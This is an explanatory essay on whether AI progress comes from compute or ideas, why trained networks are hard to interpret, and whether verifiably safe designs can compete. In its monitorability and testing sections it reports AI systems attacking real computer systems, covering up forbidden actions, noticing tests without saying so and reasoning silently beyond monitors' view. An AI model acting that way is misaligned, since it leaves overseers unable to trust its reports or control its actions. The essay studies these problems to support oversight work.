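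Learning from human feedback is based on a more conceptual idea. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. The benefit doesn't show up when progress is measured by loss. Epoch AI collected estimates that a single post-training technique can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Ho adds that learning from human feedback would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2.

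Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI introduced with o1, rests on the simple idea of rewarding correct answers. Ho and a colleague estimated that the early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, although they cost more to run. Much of the work since then has gone into building tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article from 机器之心, reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments. nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up when they adopted this training at scale, which is also consistent with a lab gaining more from carrying out the idea than from having it.

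Only the transformer and human feedback look much like breakthroughs, and the value of both became clear only as compute grew. That partly supports the case for imminence. But two breakthroughs in a decade are too few to estimate how often such ideas appear, or to tell whether the next stage of AI needs another.

### What the labs said in late 2026

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people overestimate how much compute the company's models need. He said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

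McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3 onwards, a leading model in mid-2026 would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or fifty times that ceiling. If the largest run was instead at the ceiling, compute grew only 2.6-fold a year over those six years. Compute's share of the progress would then be 47 percent if efficiency grew threefold a year, and 29 percent with Ho's figure of tenfold.

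McCandlish said "most" models, however, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The figure also covers only single training runs. Kaplan, writing the same day, agreed that better algorithms had come to account for most of the gains in ability, and thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. But 机器之心 reports that he also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. These statements are compatible because a lab can use a lot of compute to find ways of training a model with less.

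*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of progress, and it counts compute for experiments among the things that produce those algorithms.

Google DeepMind explained its own progress differently. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal capabilities index, and Decrypt reported in October 2026 that DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment. The statement gives no breakdown between the two, and organisational investment could easily include people having ideas. DeepMind and Anthropic may also have taken different routes.

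### An age of research?

Ilya Sutskever, who had once said that a network given compute and data would do amazing things, argued in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that AI was in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and would return to research from 2026, give or take a few years. Sutton also thinks the field needs new ideas. Sutskever has a stake in the matter, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, needs ideas to count for more than budgets. It has raised $3 billion, which is not enough to outspend the largest labs.

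Mertens and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their data. They doubt that any company or country can stay ahead without access to rapidly growing compute, and they expect progress at the frontier to slow if compute grows more slowly. The steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models during 2026 may support this view, if the company had managed to scale up pretraining after a long delay.

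Sutskever's division between an age of scaling and an age of research is too neat, because the Chinchilla result and trained reasoning were both advances in method that came during his age of scaling. The low compute figures for Claude are also good evidence that methods matter. But if experiments need as much compute as Kaplan thinks, an age of research will need a lot of it too. The two sides disagree less about whether labs need chips than about whether to use them for one enormous training run or many smaller ones.

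### Timing, limits on compute, and opacity

If ideas matter more than compute, it is harder to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. Forecasters can extrapolate chip production, and perhaps steady small improvements in algorithms, but they can't predict when an insight like the transformer will come. If dangerous AI requires another such insight, that insight could come next month or in twenty years. This uncertainty equally weakens confident forecasts that dangerous AI will arrive soon and confident forecasts that it won't.

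The split also affects what will happen if AI takes over AI research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, better AI could produce still better AI at an accelerating pace, even without more chips. Epoch AI finds estimates on both sides of that threshold. Ho's higher figure for efficiency growth makes acceleration more likely, but gains that depend on scale make it less likely, because AI researchers would soon run out of the compute their ideas need to work. Ho thinks this bottleneck will probably be strong, while Davidson expects it to be slight.

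Compute limits become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, so some of the most capable Claude models may fall below it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a lower threshold would help only for a limited time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it would take 10²⁵ in about 25 months at the slow rate and in seven months at the fast one. Once someone could train such a model on a single consumer chip, monitoring large computing centres would no longer prevent it.

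Two findings make this less discouraging for regulators. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a small secret project won't get the full benefit of methods that a leading lab discovered. And if ideas come from experiments, a limit on a lab's total compute would slow its search for better methods, while a limit on single training runs would let the search continue. This favours counting all the compute a lab uses, although that is harder to check than the size of single runs.

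How much of the progress came from compute and how much from ideas doesn't affect what developers know about a finished model. The transformer, Chinchilla's ratio and both kinds of reinforcement learning are all insights about how to train models, so a developer can master all of them and still be unable to explain why a model gives a particular answer.

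## Why trained networks are hard to understand, and whether scale makes it worse

Engineers write only a small part of a language model. They choose the design of the network, the formula for the loss and the rules for collecting and filtering text, and someone on the team can explain each of these decisions. Gradient descent sets the model's parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and a person could read every one without learning why GPT-3 gives the answers it does.

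Pachocki credits most of modern AI's intelligence to training a predictor, which he calls a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than the techniques developers build around it. People design a language model's network layout and training, but the abilities they care about, and any unwanted aims, are in the numerical weights set during training.

### Why having every parameter is not enough

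A developer can read, copy and change every number in its model without knowing why those numbers produce the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, this makes it hard to diagnose and fix faults, and to certify that a model is safe. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the brain, but AI researchers have much better access because they can record every artificial neuron at once, switch any of them off, and test the network on any input.

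A *neuron* in a language model is a small calculation that multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results and turns the sum into an output that later layers use. Researchers say it *fires* when this output is far from zero. A neuron's position within its layer doesn't indicate what it means, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, wouldn't change what the network computes. Researchers have to work out what a neuron means from what makes it fire and what happens when it does.

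The early results were discouraging. One neuron in a small language model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes another, in an image model, that fired on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* because they have several unrelated meanings.

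### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a passage is in French. A network with more features than neurons can still store them all by giving each feature its own pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to record whether a passage is in French, contains computer code or is about chess. Two neurons can represent any point on a flat surface, so the network can assign each feature a direction on that surface, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

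French = (1, 0)
code = (−0.5, 0.87)
chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The table shows the results.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Code reading | Chess reading |
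| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. With two, both come out at half strength, and with three they vanish. This works well if the features are rare. If each one occurs independently in 1 percent of passages, two or more occur together in only about 3 passages in 10,000. A network that gave one neuron to French and the other to code would never confuse them, but it would miss chess in 1 passage in 100. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, so it will tend to produce the overlapping arrangement, even though it is harder for people to read.

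A researcher who looks only at neuron 1 sees −0.5 for both code and chess and can't tell them apart. Someone who knows the three directions can read all three features, but training doesn't produce a list of directions, and a real network has far more than three. A network with 1,000 neurons has room for many more than 1,000 features if few of them are present at once, because two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 3 percent, compared with 50 percent in the example.

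When a network wasn't trained to be sparse and legible from the start, researchers have usually trained a second network to untangle it. The best-known kind, a *sparse autoencoder*, rewrites the activity of the neurons as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers then try to label the features.

### Tracing one answer through a model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to follow a model's computation from input to output. They trained networks to imitate the neurons of two models, a small research model with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest imitation of Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at each token. For any prompt, the researchers could then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which features contributed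 to which others and to the answer.

In one case, they gave the small model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by "(N". The model correctly completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for writing that word's first letter, and these led to a feature for writing "DAG". Other features represented being in the middle of an acronym that already contained the N.

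The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspected that it mattered mainly through *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. Their method takes attention as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

The results are impressive for a single short answer, but they cover only part of what a model does. When Ameisen and colleagues put the largest imitation in place of the small model's own neurons, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones on which it was at least 80 percent confident. Even when two networks choose the same token, they may do so through different mechanisms. For a given prompt, the researchers could add a correction that made the outputs match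 exactly, but that did not guarantee the same mechanism. So they altered features and checked whether the original model's response matched the graph's predictions. It generally did, with some deviations.

The graphs are also very large. Trimming typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, yet the trimmed graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of a few dozen words, while modern models' chains of reasoning run to thousands of words. At three hours for 30 words, a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, even if the difficulty grew only in proportion to the length.

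### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had been wrong about neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the evidence that first persuaded researchers, himself included, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks they misread it. For example, a neuron that fired on cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review.

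Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and added related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated, but watching it during training would show how each led to the next.

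In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job and another 7 percent had two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

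A pole is one side of a neuron's output, positive or negative, and counting poles separately makes neurons look cleaner. In the example with three features, the positive pole of neuron 2 means code and the negative pole means chess, so both poles are clean even though the neuron has two meanings. The 2023 studies also used other models and standards, so the change from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a measure of progress. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak firings a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

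Other researchers have found independent support for parts of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits without first training a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The link is that the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", which is right for both John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

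Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested the old observation that a model spreads each fact across many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So people can still interpret information that a network stores across many neurons, which makes this kind of storage less of an obstacle than researchers had supposed.

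### How much of a model the neuron results explain

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains separate groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of firings in the experts, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested the descriptions. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell a passage that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and had a model simulate its strong firings from the description, the simulation undid 73 percent of the repairable damage.

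These tests are good because a vague or mistaken description would fail them. They work best for strong firings, which people can describe most precisely and which affect the model most. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

However, a 2.9 percent rise in the loss is larger than it sounds. By the original Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss would have risen by about that much if DeepMind had trained it with a quarter of the compute. The comparison is rough because the model and the text were different, but quadrupling the compute can give a model new abilities. A model can also lose a rare skill with little change in its average loss. A researcher who studies only the strong firings might therefore miss the kind of unusual behaviour people worry about.

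Some experts think Cammarata's conclusions go too far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain networks mathematically, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. This is below even the pessimistic end of Yudkowsky and Soares's guess, which was 0.02 percent.

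Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be reasonable, because they measure different things. Someone who can define nine out of ten words in a foreign contract may still not know what they would be agreeing to. If each neuron independently has a 90 percent chance of having a clear label, the chance that all ten neurons in a computation have one is only about 35 percent. One unclear neuron need not ruin an explanation, but labeling neurons still falls well short of explaining what they do together.

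The unexplained remainder also matters more for safety than its size suggests. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2 to 4 percent is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Researchers can show that a model uses a certain circuit by finding it once, but to show that the model has no hidden aim, they would have to rule one out everywhere, including in the parts they don't understand.

Nobody has published an explanation of a whole frontier model. Cammarata reports similar results in open-weight models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent people from labelling neurons. But testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading labs' models, whose designs are secret. testingthewaters thinks it fair to expect at least some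 of the work to transfer, which seems right as long as those models remain similar to transformers. Africa (2026), who summarises Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, calls the most optimistic version of the essay's argument, that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

### Does opacity grow with scale?

If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, larger networks might be easier to read. In the example with French, code and chess, a third neuron would give each feature its own. But larger networks also learn more features, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is bigger.

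Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. He added ordinary improvements that other engineers had since invented to help deep networks learn. With the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. According to Africa, even when Cammarata cut layers down to very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable instead of combining unrelated concepts.

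So a larger network may have clearer concepts, at least for images. But it also has more of them, and recognising a car takes simpler computation than planning or writing a proof.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the effect of scale on language models directly, using 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons must stay on at each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. The table shows the results for four families of *dense* models, which use the whole network for every token. The third column compares the numbers of parameters in the second.

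| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

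Both sides can find support in these results. In all four families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. A person who spent one second on each needed neuron would take about 79 hours to go through a single token in the largest Gemma model and about 4 hours in the smallest.

Connections between neurons could be a bigger problem than the neurons themselves, because understanding a computation also means knowing how its parts affect one another. Among 14,000 neurons there are about 98 million possible pairs, and among 286,000 there are about 41 billion, roughly 400 times as many. The neurons in most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but nobody has shown that the number of important connections grows as slowly as the number of neurons.

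The study by inneratom-ai also raises doubts about how selective some of the neurons are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when researchers tested them only on the tokens the model sent to their expert. But they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used and did not assume the result would be the same. It also plans a separate study to test the 90 percent figure.

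AI could do much of the work of labelling neurons. If agents can write and test millions of descriptions, the number of neurons is much less of an obstacle than it would be for people, and researchers don't have to trust a description they can check against what the neuron does. It's harder to see how they would check an AI's account of an entire model, since people could not read all of it. On present evidence, scale seems to make the individual parts of a network somewhat clearer but its computations larger and harder to follow from beginning to end.

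### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers also learn about a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, which requires no knowledge of neurons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss were better at reasoning without writing it down, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiled evidence of the same strong correlation. This is the most direct measured link between scaling and opacity, because scaling reliably lowers pretraining loss. OpenAI acknowledges that the ability to reason silently is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but its researchers expect monitoring by this method to become harder as models scale.

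Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

This has changed what interpretability researchers work on. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another was that Claude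 and other AI systems had misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AI going well. Two of the leading teams no longer make full understanding their main aim, which supports the premise that nobody will achieve it in time. Neither decision proves that it is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency.

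Partial understanding can still be very useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into text, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry much of their information.

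Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The tool's main weakness is that training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable. A description could be persuasive and wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

### Do people need to understand AI to control it?

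People already rely on many things that nobody fully understands, including drugs, markets and one another's brains. Brains are a better comparison for AI than drugs, since people can lie. Employers still hire people, and courts judge them, without examining their brains. But people have a lot of experience with human motives, which are similar from one person to the next. A dishonest employee is also only one person, working at human speed, while a dishonest AI might run as thousands of copies with the same aims.

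Governments manage markets without being able to explain every price, mostly by setting rules, watching for trouble and intervening when something breaks. The same approach would probably work for AI systems whose mistakes people can reverse. Markets still crash under this approach, and its usual defence is that economies recover. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is about harm that may be permanent, so a record of coping with crashes is little evidence that the approach would be adequate.

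In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the more specific objection that AI should be easier to control than people, because developers can see and change everything inside it. A parent or teacher can influence a child's brain only indirectly, through words, rewards and punishments. A developer can use gradient descent to adjust every parameter towards the desired behaviour, and can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point to see what it does. On this view, it is misleading to call a network a black box just because people can't explain it.

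Later work confirms that this access is valuable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers could use individual neurons to steer open models about as well as trained methods. Neurons were also better at detecting harmful text than keyword searches, though usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. But the researchers could compare that model with the version from before the further training, which they couldn't do for an aim that emerged during pretraining.

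Gradient descent also gives developers control only over what they can measure. When a program learned to pick up shields, the reward never showed the problem. Lindsey writes that Anthropic still needs interpretability to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, among other things. Belrose and Pope are right that developers have far more power over an AI than anyone has over a person, but that power would be much safer to rely on if developers could tell what their changes had done.

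Another reply is that developers only need to test how a model behaves, and can leave its workings to researchers. This is sensible for ordinary faults, and testing measures what people care about. But tests can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handled a billion requests a day would fail about 300,000 times a day.

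That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The findings about Claude Opus 4.6 weaken this assumption, since a model may notice a test without saying so. Good scores can also mislead if the test misses knowledge that the model still has. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who only asked questions could have concluded that it was gone.

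## Whether AI designed to be safe or verifiable can compete with scaled-up training

If ordinary training produces systems that nobody understands, developers could try building AI in some other way, so that people can understand it or prove that it is safe. The bitter lesson suggests an argument that such designs will lose:

1. A safe design depends on structure that people choose, because people have to understand it or prove things about it.
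2. General methods beat built-in structure as compute grows.
3. Developers compete, and the market rewards the most capable system.
4. Therefore opaque systems will win, even if everyone would prefer safe ones.

The *safety tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that this tax gives developers a reason to skip safety measures. Many companies would accept a small tax to avoid accidents, so the argument depends on how large the tax is and whether it grows.

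### From a compute penalty to a delay

Suppose a safe design needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one to reach the same ability, and effective compute grows g times a year for both. The safe design will match today's best ordinary system once effective compute has grown k-fold. This takes t years, where g^t = k, so

delay = ln k / ln g

If k is 100 and g is 12, the delay is 4.61 / 2.48, or about 1.9 years. A growth rate of 12 is near the low end of recent estimates, so the table also shows a rate of 50.

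| Compute penalty (k) | Delay if g = 12 | Delay if g = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

These delays are short for such large penalties, but AI changes a lot in two years. If task length grows tenfold a year, as METR found, a model 1.9 years behind could only do tasks about a seventieth as long.

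The formula assumes that both designs have the same budget and benefit equally from new methods. A safety project with a hundredth of a leading lab's compute would be 1.9 years behind even if its design were just as efficient. If its design were also only a hundredth as efficient, it would be 3.7 years behind.

The most important assumption is that k stays the same as compute grows, because whether k rises or falls matters more in the long run than its size today. If the bitter lesson applies, k should rise. With g at 12, if k doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, the safe design would fall another 0.3 years behind every year, and a delay of 1.9 years would become 3.4 after five years. If k halved instead, the safe design would catch up in about six years.

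### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured such a penalty in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set most of the weights (the parameters that connect one part of a network to another) to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

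Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a fixed target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates which kind it is, and attention copies that information to the end of the text.

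A second circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Developers can rarely predict a failure from knowing how a model works.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With g at 12, that is a delay of 1.9 to 2.8 years. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's useful numbers are scattered among zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the inefficiency, but argue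 that even specially designed chips could not remove all of it, because the wiring for scattered numbers takes up space. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way.

How the penalty changes with scale is less clear. When the researchers made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. But they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and nobody has measured the penalty in a large model. If the penalty stayed 100- to 1,000-fold, matching GPT-3 with 2020 methods would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which a leading lab could probably afford.

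Gao and colleagues want to build interpretable models of about that strength, so that researchers know what kinds of circuit to look for in stronger ones. These models wouldn't have to compete with the stronger models they help researchers study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some encouragement. It reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, far more than in ordinary models.

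Of the main proposals, this one fits the argument best, since people imposed a structure and doing so took a great deal of compute. However, they imposed only sparsity and let the model learn Python for itself. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models are already readable, developers may also get some of the benefit without the extra compute.

### Where legible models lose nothing

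For some tasks, using an interpretable model may not reduce accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). In one of her examples, a short rule used only a defendant's age, sex and number of earlier offences to predict whether they would be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use and that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

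Rudin also gave a general reason to expect this. When data are noisy, many models often fit them about equally well, and if there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple.

Rudin's argument works best for data in tables, where every column already has a meaning. A language model starts with a string of tokens and has to learn which patterns matter. Web text also contains so many facts and skills that any good model of it is probably enormous, so a simple one may not exist. Rudin discussed image networks that explain their decisions by pointing to similar parts of training images, with little loss of accuracy, but a trained network still determines what counts as similar. Her work is a good reason for a court or hospital to try a simple model first, but a much weaker reason to expect that a legible system could plan or do research as well as the best opaque ones.

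### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and his co-authors would let the most capable part of the system remain opaque. Their proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, surrounds it with three other parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states exactly which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

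One of their examples is a laboratory that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate the structure of molecules to disease, and the specification would limit the risk that a sequence could help someone make a pathogen. An AI would have to show that each sequence was within the limit before the laboratory made it.

The AI that does the work can be a large network trained in the usual way, so the first step of the argument fails for that part, and the whole system can benefit from scaling. But the bitter lesson may still apply to the world model, which contains the kind of human ideas about the world that Sutton advised researchers not to build in.

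Dalrymple and colleagues answer that engineers already write good models by hand for controlled settings such as aircraft, and that AI could write models of more complex settings as readable programs. They add that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, so people may be able to understand a world model even when they can't understand the AI that acts in it. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, but the model could list everything people might do, and the proof would have to hold in every case.

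This is convincing for chess and plausible for a DNA laboratory, but harder to believe for an AI that runs a company. A proof that must hold whatever anyone does might rule out nearly every useful action, which would be a very high safety tax.

Another argument that good enough world models are possible is that an AI would need to predict the world well to reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity. That is probably true, but the AI's knowledge might exist only in a network's parameters, where people could not check it.

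A proof is also only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that someone has proved safe will in fact be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, this is 90 percent for a plan of 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for a plan of 10,000 steps. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a single DNA sequence than for an agent that works alone for weeks.

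Some researchers doubt that verification can work in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for any program that labels every AI agent safe or unsafe, there is an agent it mislabels. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself, then acts dangerously if the program labels it safe and safely if the program labels it unsafe.

The theorem is correct, but it does little to undermine Guaranteed Safe AI. Suppose a verifier labels an agent safe only when it has a valid proof, and labels every other agent unsafe. It can never wrongly approve the contrary agent, so the mistake the theorem guarantees is rejecting an agent that would have behaved safely. Developers would lose some useful systems this way, but the verifier would not approve a dangerous agent as long as the world model and specification were right.

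### When AI writes the proofs

Proving that software is correct has traditionally taken a huge amount of expert labour. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for each line of code in CompCert, a verified program that translates other programs into a form computers can run. If safe AI needed this much expert labour, it would have little chance of keeping up with scaled-up training.

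AI has started to do some of that work. By late 2025, coding assistants could write proofs with guidance from human experts, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* extrapolates that they will do so without this guidance within years. The team behind Dafny, a programming language for verified software, proposed a tool in which a language model adds the logical notes that an automatic verifier often needs to complete a proof. Most software developers have never learned the logic needed to write them.

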